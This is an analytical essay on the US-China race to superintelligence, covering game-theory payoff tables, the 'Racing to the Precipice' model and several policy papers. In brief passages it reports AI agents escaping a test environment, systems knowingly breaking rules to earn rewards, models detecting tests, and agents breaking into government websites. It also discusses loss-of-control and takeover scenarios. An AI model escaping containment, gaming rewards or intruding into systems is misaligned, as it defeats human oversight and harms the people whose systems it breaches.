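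He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and tools for running code, and he called research on controlling such hybrids extremely primitive. He was right about the direction of the technology, since the AI agents that escaped their test environment in July 2026 were language models with tools.

Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He rejected the excuse that a company might want to hide its plan from competitors, because a company that lost the race would much prefer its rival's AGI to be under control. This is a good point about the last stage of a race, but before then a company may have a commercial reason for secrecy, because methods that make a model follow instructions also make it a better product.

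The second premise is a forecast. Tegmark had good evidence that nobody could control AGI in 2024, but that doesn't show that nobody will be able to when AGI arrives. He called success "highly unlikely", not impossible. If loss of control is not certain, whether it makes sense to race depends on how likely it is and how bad it would be.

### How the best choice changes

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a table to show how supporters of racing see the choice. Each country either holds back or races. Each cell lists America's result first, and a higher number is better for that country.

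| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **America races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

America gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever China does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

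Now suppose that a country that races may lose control of its AI, and that both countries get −10 if either does. Say the chance of this is 10 per cent if one country races and 20 per cent if both do, because each cuts more corners when the other is close. A country that races alone then gets 4 with a probability of 90 per cent and −10 otherwise, an average of 2.6. The country that held back gets 0 or −10 with the same probabilities, an average of −1. If both race, each gets 2 with a probability of 80 per cent and −10 otherwise, an average of −0.4.

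| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 3, 3 | −1, 2.6 |
| **America races** | 2.6, −1 | −0.4, −0.4 |

America's best choice now depends on China's. If China holds back, America should too, because holding back gives it a payoff of 3 and racing gives it 2.6. If China races, America should still race, because holding back would not protect it from an AI that escaped in China. This is a trust dilemma, in which each country would hold back if it were sure that the other would.

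With these numbers, racing alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of losing control passes one in 14, or about 7 per cent. If a race between the two countries raised that chance above 25 per cent, America would do better to hold back even while China raced, because joining in would add more danger than it removed. Tegmark's conclusion holds without an agreement only above that 25 per cent threshold.

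The result also depends on how much worse losing control of AI is than losing to a rival. If the two are equally bad, so that losing control counts as 0 instead of −10, racing alone is worthwhile until the chance of losing control reaches 25 per cent. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about racing if one of them is more afraid of a Chinese victory. A reader who commented on Tegmark's essay put Amodei's estimate of catastrophe at 5 to 25 per cent, which is almost entirely between the two thresholds.

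Tegmark quoted the film *WarGames*, in which a computer concludes that the only winning move is not to play. Another reader replied that the only winning move was instead "agreement". The second table supports this reply, since a country that doesn't race while its rival does gets the worst result.

### Tool AI

Tegmark thought countries could start to hold back without a treaty. He defined tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. His examples included AI for medicine, self-driving cars and teaching. He also counted the military AI of the time as tool AI, because commanders do not want to lose control of their weapons.

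Tegmark wanted countries to develop tool AI at full speed, subject to binding national safety standards like those for drugs and aircraft. AGI would fail the standards until somebody showed how to control it, which would give companies a strong financial reason to find out how. He wanted developers to prove safety with numbers, noting that regulators expect a jet engine to have less than a 0.0001 per cent chance of failing per hour of use, and a nuclear reactor to have less than a 0.0001 per cent chance of a meltdown per year. He wanted the rules to cover the development of potentially uncontrollable AGI as well as its release.

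In his view, China and the United States would each adopt standards out of self-interest, as they had for drugs. They would then harmonise their rules and press other countries to follow. He thought beneficial AGI would be worth the wait even if it took another couple of decades.

The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks. A country that approves a dangerous drug mostly harms its own patients, and its rivals have no reason to rush out the same drug. A dangerous AGI puts everyone at risk, and if it turns out to be controllable, the country that permitted it may gain power over the others. A self-interested government would therefore set strict standards only if it already thought AGI was likely to escape human control. If it put the risk at 1 per cent, it might set lax ones.

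The definition is also hard to apply. Whether a model counts as "AI that we can control" can change when a company connects it to new tools or lets it work alone for longer. Regulators would have to decide when a general model that answers questions, writes software and runs errands had stopped being a tool.

But a government can start with national standards at once. America leads in AI, so American rules would cover the companies closest to AGI whether or not China copied them. The mandatory tests Amodei proposed in June 2026 resemble Tegmark's standards in some ways, but Amodei wanted companies to keep developing more powerful AI, while Tegmark wanted them to stop short of AGI until they could show it was safe.

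### *Racing to the Precipice*

Tegmark assumed that racers cut corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had used a mathematical model to show why they might.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c − s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

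A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team lowers its safety level, *s*, by a small amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/µ*. Winning is worth *s × e* more to it than losing, so it expects to gain *εse/µ*. But with *n* teams it wins one time in *n*, and its AI is now more likely to fail by *ε*, so it also expects to lose *ε/n*. Teams stop lowering their safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s = µ/(en)*. The chance of a disaster is therefore 1 − *µ/(en)*, or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

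Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if each team knows only its own capability, and if every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2, which means that differences in capability can be twice as large as the most a team can gain by abandoning safety:

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
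|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

"Racing to the Precipice", a paper by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. In the model, a disaster is more likely when there are more teams or more enmity between them. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that it is also more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that learns its closest rival is just behind has a reason to drop precautions.

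Neither result always holds. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a lot, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. When enmity is low and capability matters little, the race can also be safer if teams know everyone's capability rather than only their own.

Opponents of racing can cite Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which enmity between teams makes a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. But they also recommended merging teams, which was part of Aschenbrenner's proposal for a single government project. Chip controls that keep a Chinese developer away from the frontier also reduce the number of teams.

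The model even gives some support to the idea of using a lead to take more precautions. When everyone's capability is known, the leading team sets its safety level at its margin over the second team divided by the enmity between them, because at that level the second team gains nothing by cutting its own precautions to overtake. A leader with a margin of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5 takes every precaution. If enmity rises to 1, it takes half as many. Chip controls would therefore make the leader more careful if they widened its margin by a larger proportion than they increased enmity, though both effects are hard to measure.

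The result about knowledge seems to count against inspections, which would show each country how close the other was. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, which inspections are meant to support. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy may make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

Among other simplifications, the model assumes that teams choose their safety level once and that everyone agrees on how much danger each level involves. Real developers disagree about the danger, so a team might take large risks while believing it was being careful. The percentages show the direction of each factor's effect under the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

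### *The Manhattan Trap*

Several academic papers have since tried to rebut the case for racing using its own assumptions. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two of them. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

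One danger is war. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they think that Beijing might attack an American project before it was finished. America could avoid this in three ways, and Katzke and Futerman find problems with all of them:

- Beijing might not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing and America would have no need to.
- America might hide the project, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide.
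- Beijing might expect to win the race itself, but then the race would be so close that America would have no time to spare for safety.

Loss of control is another danger. An AI that could defeat every other country's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress or intervene to stop it. Such a leap would leave the least time to develop new methods of control.

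Even if America kept control of its AI, the few people who commanded it would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies. A company, a project leader or part of the security establishment could more easily carry out a coup. Katzke and Futerman prefer an American-led world to one that China or Russia dominates, but they doubt that American democracy would survive winning the race.

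They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Neither would start a race if it could be sure that the other would not, so both need a way to check.

Katzke and Futerman also show how a rational government could still decide to build superintelligence. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its own superintelligence would escape, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If Washington regards loss of control and Chinese dominance as equally bad, it will go ahead, even though this risks human extinction. The example implies that imperfect inspections could be enough, if they cut the chance of a secret Chinese project from 20 per cent to below 10.

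The argument depends on governments wanting security more than dominance. A government that cared enough about being the only superpower would rather race alone than have both countries hold back, and it would face a prisoner's dilemma again. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" suggests that some Americans do care about this, and Katzke and Futerman cite the phrase as one that would alarm Beijing.

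Their hopes for inspection are less convincing. They expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to have few links with the rest of the economy, like the technologies that governments have successfully inspected. But the companies closest to AGI make their money selling general-purpose models and use many of the same chips to develop the next ones, so an inspector would have to tell a commercial model from an early version of a forbidden one.

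### *Against racing to AGI*

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with four assumptions that motivate racing: AGI is feasible soon, it gives a decisive strategic advantage to whoever controls it alone, a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and some other country is racing or will be. They accept all four at first, and still find five ways that AI could cause at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

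- a misaligned AI takes over;
- a person or group uses an aligned AI to dominate the world;
- a country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI;
- one disruption after another weakens society until it collapses;
- competition leads people to hand over power to AI systems gradually, until they can't take it back.

Solving alignment would by itself prevent only the first of these dangers. Preventing the others also requires laws, treaties and working institutions, which take time to create, however good the AI is. People who want to race so that they can use the best models to solve alignment are therefore ignoring most of what could go wrong.

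Supporters of racing have a serious argument that slowing AI down would slow alignment research too. Researchers may learn little about superhuman AI by studying weaker systems, and more capable AI could do some of the research itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply with a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its AI stays below the level of capability the developer knows how to handle. Much safety research consists of tests that warn a developer when it is close to that limit, and these warnings are of little use if racing keeps the developer from stopping.

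They also point out that if racing doubles the pace of AI development, researchers can use each generation for only half as long before a more dangerous one replaces it. They will therefore have done less safety work by the time AI reaches any given level of capability.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether winning would bring dominance. A country might have to be many generations ahead, for example at a thirtieth level of AI while its rival was at the fifteenth. That would be hard, because the rival could steal the finished model, distil it, or sabotage the project. These doubts weaken the fear of losing a race. They also weaken the fear of war, because a country has less reason to attack a project that will not give its rival a decisive advantage.

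The payoffs they use do not prove their case. To reflect the risks, they lower the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1 in the first table and change nothing else. Racing is still better whatever the rival does, because it yields 4 rather than 3 if the rival does not race and 1 rather than 0 if it does. They set aside the possibility that human extinction is much worse than a rival's victory, which would have changed the game into a trust dilemma.

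Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion depends on the claim that a country's choice affects its rival's choice. If a two-sided race is valued at 1, holding back is better when it reduces the chance that the rival races by more than about 33 percentage points. For example, if America's restraint would lower the chance of China racing from 90 to 50 per cent, America could expect 1.5 from holding back and 1.3 from racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the exact figure means little, but the effect would clearly have to be large. Judging whether American restraint could influence Beijing that much requires evidence about China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will.

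### The triple risk

In October 2026 the same two philosophers and Matthew Rendall published a version for scholars of international relations, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung 2026). They warn that the United States could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of AI. The first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races. They think analysts who leave out the third miss the most important danger.

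Rendall and colleagues think a preventive war is less likely than Katzke and Futerman do. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or America bombing the other's data centres over what looks like harmless research. But they think a government might take the risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each country could overestimate its own strength and enter a crisis expecting to win.

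On loss of control, Rendall and colleagues had evidence that did not exist when Tegmark wrote. They cite investigations of the Hugging Face incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to earn rewards, and OpenAI's report on its GPT-6 Astra model for the concern that leading systems can often tell when they are being tested. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. The survey supports taking the danger seriously, though power-seeking AI need not be powerful enough to escape control.

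Rendall and colleagues also answer Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead would give America time to make AI safe. He assumed that America could reach superintelligence without provoking an attack and then get Beijing to accept its terms, and that Washington would want a safety regime once it had won. They note that the Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment.

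Much of their case depends on their view that China is not yet racing to superintelligence, so America could still avoid provoking it into a race. If they are wrong, a race would still be dangerous, but American restraint couldn't prevent it.

The paper also explains the danger better than it explains what to do about it. Rendall and colleagues concede that nobody knows whether countries could verify a ban, or would accept the monitoring it required. They expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and then counting advanced chips would not be enough. So they put more hope in safety research that America can do by itself and give away. No country wants its rival's AI to escape human control, and during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear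 weapons.

The nuclear example is encouraging, but a lock does not make a warhead less powerful, while alignment methods could make AI slower or more expensive to develop. If they did, a rival in a close race might ignore them. Sharing the methods would still be worthwhile, and someone who wants America to lead could support it too.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also reason from national self-interest, and argue that it could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Dung co-wrote this paper and three of the four papers in all, so their agreement does not come from four independent groups.

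### Two camps

A year after his attack on the entente, Tegmark (2025) used the same distinction to divide the AI safety community into two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* People in Camp A want to "race to superintelligence safely". They think superintelligence is inevitable, often because of China or commercial competition, and would rather their own country or company built it first. People in Camp B do not want to race, because they expect the result to be uncontrollable or to leave most people powerless.

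Tegmark used two public statements to separate the camps. Members of both, including Amodei and Altman, had signed a 2023 statement that AI posed a risk of extinction. Tegmark then invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement against superintelligence, and none did. One employee told him he would have signed but feared for his career. Tegmark also thought Camp A tended to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B wanted binding rules.

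Many of the replies were critical. One commenter objected that asking people which side they were on would push them into factions instead of encouraging them to examine particular beliefs. The commenter also thought Tegmark should have distinguished those who never want superintelligence from those who want to wait until it is safe. Others answered that both groups currently want a halt and can argue about the rest after they get one. Another reader proposed a third group, people so uncertain about both stopping the race and solving alignment that they want to support both efforts. A critic called that group "fake", saying almost nobody who claimed to belong to it acted accordingly.

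*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a post written in reply, classified work rather than people. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build aligned superintelligence later. Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go as well as possible if the race continues. Someone can work on either plan and still hope the other succeeds. The writer, who is pessimistic about alignment, thought Plan 2 received far more money, so even donors with more hope for Plan 2 might do more good by giving to Plan 1.

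This better describes people such as Mowshowitz, who supports chip controls but opposes racing, and who does not fit well into either of Tegmark's two camps. Amodei does not fit neatly either. He belongs to Camp A on racing, but by June 2026 he was asking for mandatory safety tests. Tegmark was right, though, that the 2025 statement exposed a real disagreement that the 2023 statement had hidden, because people can agree that AI might kill everyone without agreeing to stop.

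### Who would enforce a pause

People who reject a pause often accept much of what its supporters say about the danger. A commenter on Tegmark's post who leaned towards Camp A complained that advocates of a ban ignored politics, referring to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued that a ban would need a much broader treaty than any that exists, while Russia was at war in Europe and, he believed, China was preparing to invade Taiwan. He would have taken a narrower proposal more seriously, such as one modelled on the Iran nuclear deal or the New START treaty between the United States and Russia.

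Another commenter, who apparently worked at OpenAI, thought a prohibition would drive companies or countries to develop AI in secret, which would be terrible for safety. He also objected that there was no agreed definition of superintelligence. Tegmark had already argued that experts could settle the wording of a law once there was enough political will to have one, as they did with laws against child pornography. That works if people agree on the central cases and disagree only at the edges. Superintelligence may not have a clear central case, because companies approach it by improving the same general models they already sell.

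Commenters on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* collected other reasons for thinking that a pause might go badly:

- The longer it lasted, the more likely something would go wrong politically.
- The bureaucracy that enforced it might stifle useful innovation and get in the way of sensible AI policy.
- World leaders might refuse to stop until they had seen a frightening demonstration of what AI could do.

Some people think the best plan is to build the frightening AI first, use it to rally governments, and then devote their lead time to safety. This plan requires a company or government to stop just when its technology has proved most powerful.

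A defender of the 2025 statement replied that people can sometimes hold back without a law. In 1975 scientists voluntarily paused some research on recombinant DNA. But the scientists were a small group who mostly knew one another, and no government believed the research would decide a war.

Relying on a pause without enforcement is risky, because in a trust dilemma a country that stops alone may do worst, but this is a weaker argument against seeking one. Under Katzke and Futerman's assumptions, a ban would be worth signing once the chance of a rival cheating fell below the chance of a disaster in one's own laboratory. Chip registries and visits to data centres might make cheating that unlikely without catching every violation.

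### If alignment proves tractable

Those who expect alignment to work answer Tegmark more directly, by rejecting his premise that control will come too late. The Camp A commenter did not believe that humanity would have only one attempt at superintelligence. In the commenter's view, developers could learn how nearly as capable systems fail and correct the mistakes before building the next one.

One commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, who wanted as much international coordination as possible, listed other arguments that he could not confidently dismiss. Current models seem to understand the idea of accepting correction reasonably well, so developers might be able to train for it if they did not push capabilities too far. AI might not suddenly improve itself beyond human control. A superintelligence might also care slightly about people, which might be enough for it to leave humanity a share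 of the solar system. He knew the counterarguments, but was less than 75 per cent confident of the pessimistic view on any of these questions.

Others thought this was too generous to the optimists. One insisted that people who claim AGI can be made safe should have to defend the claim in public against strong technical criticism, and that many of those with influence or funding don't do so.

Racing also makes the optimists' hopes less likely to come true. Developers can learn from weaker systems only if they have time to study them, and training for correction works best if they are willing to stop at a level they can still control. A commenter on Tegmark's post said he had once wanted to build AI "before someone evil" and had changed his mind when he realised how hard alignment was.

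A person can be fairly optimistic about alignment and still oppose racing. In the second table, racing alone is a mistake even though developers keep control nine times out of ten when one country races. Racing alone would be worthwhile only if they kept control more than 13 times out of 14, or if a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as an AI that nobody could control.

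## Whether China is racing and whether it would bargain

In a trust dilemma, a country does best to hold back as long as its rival does too. Much of the case for an American race therefore rests on the claim that China is already racing to superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who warned in 2018 against talk of an AI race, thinks this is largely untrue. The evidence mostly supports him about what Beijing is doing now, but it is less useful for predicting what Beijing would do if American companies seemed close to AGI.

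### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a 2025 paper that became a book chapter in 2026. He argued that the story of a race between America and China for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction", according to an extract in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. In its strong form, he wrote, the story circulates almost only in the West and does not match how China frames its own AI development. Many of the people who promote it gain from it through investment or lighter regulation. He thought a race to AGI did exist, but mainly among American companies.

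Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They compare the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated a foreign threat. But a company that profits from fear of China can still be right about China, so the stronger part of the argument is the evidence about what the Chinese government and Chinese companies do.

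Whether China is racing also depends on what counts as racing. It could mean that the government is trying to build superintelligence first, that companies are trying to without being told to, or only that the country is competing for markets. Ó hÉigeartaigh mainly denies the first. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, wrote that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI", but accepted that rivalry with America in AI was inevitable for now. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, make two independent claims, that there is no race and that it would not be worth running.

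### What Beijing plans and pays for

The AI+ Initiative is China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI. As Transformer points out, it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Like the 2015 Internet+ plan, it aims to spread applications across industries. Its most urgent purposes are to boost the economy and ease China's demographic problems.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, commits China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is tentative, though, and the Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which could mean a tool for many industries. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country can gain a great deal by adopting electricity early, but having it a year sooner does not give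 it permanent dominance over other countries.

China's 2017 AI plan, which set the goal of leading the world by 2030, included a target of 1 trillion yuan for the size of the AI industry. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely put that at about $190 billion in today's money. This was about a fifth more than the $155 billion that a commercial forecast already expected for China's AI market by 2030, and less than the $224 billion it expected for America's. Some forecasters think AGI could more than double output per person in a single year, so a government that expected AGI would presumably have aimed higher. But Chinese officials wrote the plan five years before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what they want now.

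A government can misrepresent its plans more easily than its spending. One that wanted AGI soon and had few advanced chips would probably pool them in one or two laboratories. Transformer found no concerted move to centralise compute, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a Manhattan Project for AGI. Instead, Beijing has tried to increase the supply of compute and data to firms of all sizes, as a government would if it mainly wanted businesses to use AI. Bank of China, a state-owned lender, has announced 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) of investment in AI, but this is support for an industry, not a state-run laboratory.

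The American government would not clearly pass the same test. American AGI projects are private, and Rendall and colleagues note that the government's repeated loosening of chip controls does not look like consistent racing either. The two countries differ much more in what their companies spend. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese start-up, has raised about $2 billion in total, including its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

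China's modest spending on AI is weak evidence of low ambition, because China can't buy all the advanced chips it wants. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, it would not make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scaling. The chip controls may therefore be part of the reason for China's restraint, which could end if the shortage did. Supporters of the controls can cite this as a sign that the policy is working, and it weakens the argument that China's modest spending proves the controls unnecessary.

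The largest Chinese programme that might serve a race is in chips. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review, describes Huawei's effort to rebuild China's whole semiconductor supply chain so that it can support advanced AI hardware. An AGI project would need such a supply chain, but so would a country that wanted ordinary data centres and had lost access to foreign suppliers. The programme is therefore consistent with China either racing or not racing.

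### What the laboratories and scientists want

The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI, and the companies have caught up quickly. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, who doubt that China is racing, say that Zhipu's GLM-4 and DeepSeek's V3, both from 2024, matched the performance of the best Western models, though other estimates put Chinese models months behind. If an American company is racing when it declares AGI as its goal and releases models near the frontier, these companies are racing too. But they have much less compute, and Kyle Chan describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress", namely efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

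Chinese companies also publish many of their best models for anyone to download, and Beijing has encouraged them. This suggests that Beijing is not seeking a decisive strategic advantage, since a government that was would be unlikely to share the models with its rivals. But a company that is behind wins users and goodwill by publishing its models and gives up little, because the leader already has better ones. Beijing might stop encouraging this if a Chinese model took the lead.

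There are already some signs of secrecy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States over security concerns. Governments do this with people whose knowledge they consider strategic. But Rendall and colleagues are right that neither China nor the United States has imposed anything like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

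The ambitions of private companies matter more to safety advocates than to hawks. A company can lose control of its AI whether or not its government wants a race, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's point about Beijing does not remove the danger from a Chinese laboratory. Hawks would reply that Beijing could take over whatever the companies built.

Chinese scientists disagree about how to reach AGI more than their American counterparts do. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will get there. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, think that true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. A government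 with such advisers has little reason to race, though Zhu's institute exists to find another route to AGI.

### Reading a closed government

Nearly all of this evidence is public. If China's leaders had secretly decided to race, they could still publish AI+ and give the same speeches about electricity. They would also have made the decision recently, since few governments took AGI seriously before ChatGPT. Older documents are therefore almost useless for detecting it.

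Public plans are still some evidence of what China is doing, because Chinese officials and companies act on them. When provinces and firms follow a plan to develop factory software, they use engineers and chips that a race would need. A secret programme on the scale of the American companies would require hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which are scarce in China, and somebody would probably notice the data centres. A small programme could stay hidden but would be less likely to win.

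Much of the published case against the race story comes from a small group. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote "The Most Dangerous Fiction" and co-wrote the article in The Wire China, one of his co-authors wrote the Transformer history, and Rendall and colleagues rely on him for several of their claims. Other China specialists read the evidence similarly. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says the Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years' time. But Transformer chose to quote him, and a hawkish publication would have found other experts.

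Rendall and colleagues cite one report that points the other way, an October 2025 NBC News article about China starting to discuss superintelligence. Such discussion does not amount to a programme, though in Washington a programme soon followed.

### How a country that is not racing could start

Washington's view of AGI changed within about two years of ChatGPT's release, and Beijing's could change as quickly. Delaney, who examined the deterrence argument, expects China to monitor American AI closely. He also argues that an American superintelligence that escaped and disempowered both countries would be no better for China than one that America used to dominate China.

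So alarm could push Beijing in two directions. If it feared American dominance, it might pool its chips and race, or try to stop the American project. Triolo thinks Beijing might move against Taiwan, when it otherwise would not have, if it believed American companies were close to AGI using chips made there. If Beijing mainly feared the AI itself, it would have a reason to bargain. The Brazilian magazine Veja reported in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal and several American government websites in 2026. Incidents like these give both governments a reason to fear the AI itself.

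A mistaken belief that the other country is racing can also start a race. Let *p* be the probability one government assigns to the other racing. With the trust dilemma payoffs given earlier, the expected payoff is 3(1 − *p*) − *p* = 3 − 4*p* for holding back and 2.6(1 − *p*) − 0.4*p* = 2.6 − 3*p* for racing. Holding back is better only if *p* is below 0.4.

Suppose that neither government wants to race, and that each puts the chance of the other racing at 20 per cent. Both hold back. Then commentators persuade Washington that the chance is 60 per cent. Washington starts to race, which gives Beijing a good reason to race too. The commentators' estimate was wrong when they made it, but it led to the race they warned about. The 40 per cent threshold above which a government races comes from invented payoffs, but any trust dilemma has some such threshold.

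This is what Ó hÉigeartaigh means when he warns of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Rendall and colleagues agree that China might feel compelled to race if the story took hold. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America heard a small example of the story's effect at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Washington had just released its AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that America is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant told her group that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This was one remark at one meeting, but it shows how the story could weaken the Chinese officials and scientists whom American safety advocates most want to succeed.

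Ó hÉigeartaigh's own account raises a difficulty for the argument. If American companies are mainly racing each other, they would keep building even if everyone stopped talking about China. Beijing would still see the data centres and the new models, and might be just as alarmed. Changing the rhetoric would help most if it came with American restraint.

### What China has proposed

The Chinese government has been asking for international rules on AI since at least 2023. Its Global AI Governance Initiative that year called for testing systems according to their level of risk and supported talks on a United Nations institution to govern AI. In February 2025, alongside an AI summit in Paris, leading Chinese scientists and policy experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, with government support, as a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. Premier Li Qiang announced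 another governance plan that year, which called for common technical standards.

Some Chinese scientists and officials share the specific fears of Western safety advocates. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements from both countries. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. A national standards committee told providers of generative AI to be careful with models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not try to measure how common such views are, but they describe the Chinese scholars worried about human survival as an influential minority.

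The same standards show that "safety" has a wider meaning in Beijing. They treat content that violates "core Socialist values" as a main security risk and require providers to suspend users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" requests three times in a row or five times in a day. An agreement on AI safety would have to separate the risk of losing control of AI from the control of political speech, and American negotiators would be wary of rules that helped Chinese censors.

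Chinese and Western scientists have gone further in unofficial meetings than their governments have. Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that began in 2023, proposed red lines and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them, and asked leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Yao and HongJiang Zhang, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, were among the major signatories. The United States later put the academy on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. It has also left Chinese institutions out of the international network of AI safety institutes, so some of the Chinese scientists most open to an agreement have had the least contact with the American officials who would negotiate it.

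It is hard to tell from the official proposals whether Beijing would accept a limit that required it to give something up. The 2023 initiative also asked countries to share AI knowledge, release technology under open-source terms and make sure that no country falls behind. These terms favour a follower, and America, as the leader, would make most of the concessions. The proposals do not commit China to capping its own computing power or admitting inspectors to its data centres. But Washington has not offered a binding deal either, so nobody has tested how Beijing would respond to one.

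In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union, which did not yet have a bomb, refused to accept the controls before the Americans gave up their bombs. Rendall and colleagues expect plans for an international AI agency to meet some of the same obstacles. China might see a joint halt today as a way to freeze America's lead, even if American safety advocates were sincere in proposing it.

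### The dialogue of 2026

Earlier in 2026 Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. By November he was explaining why the United States should talk to China about AI safety.

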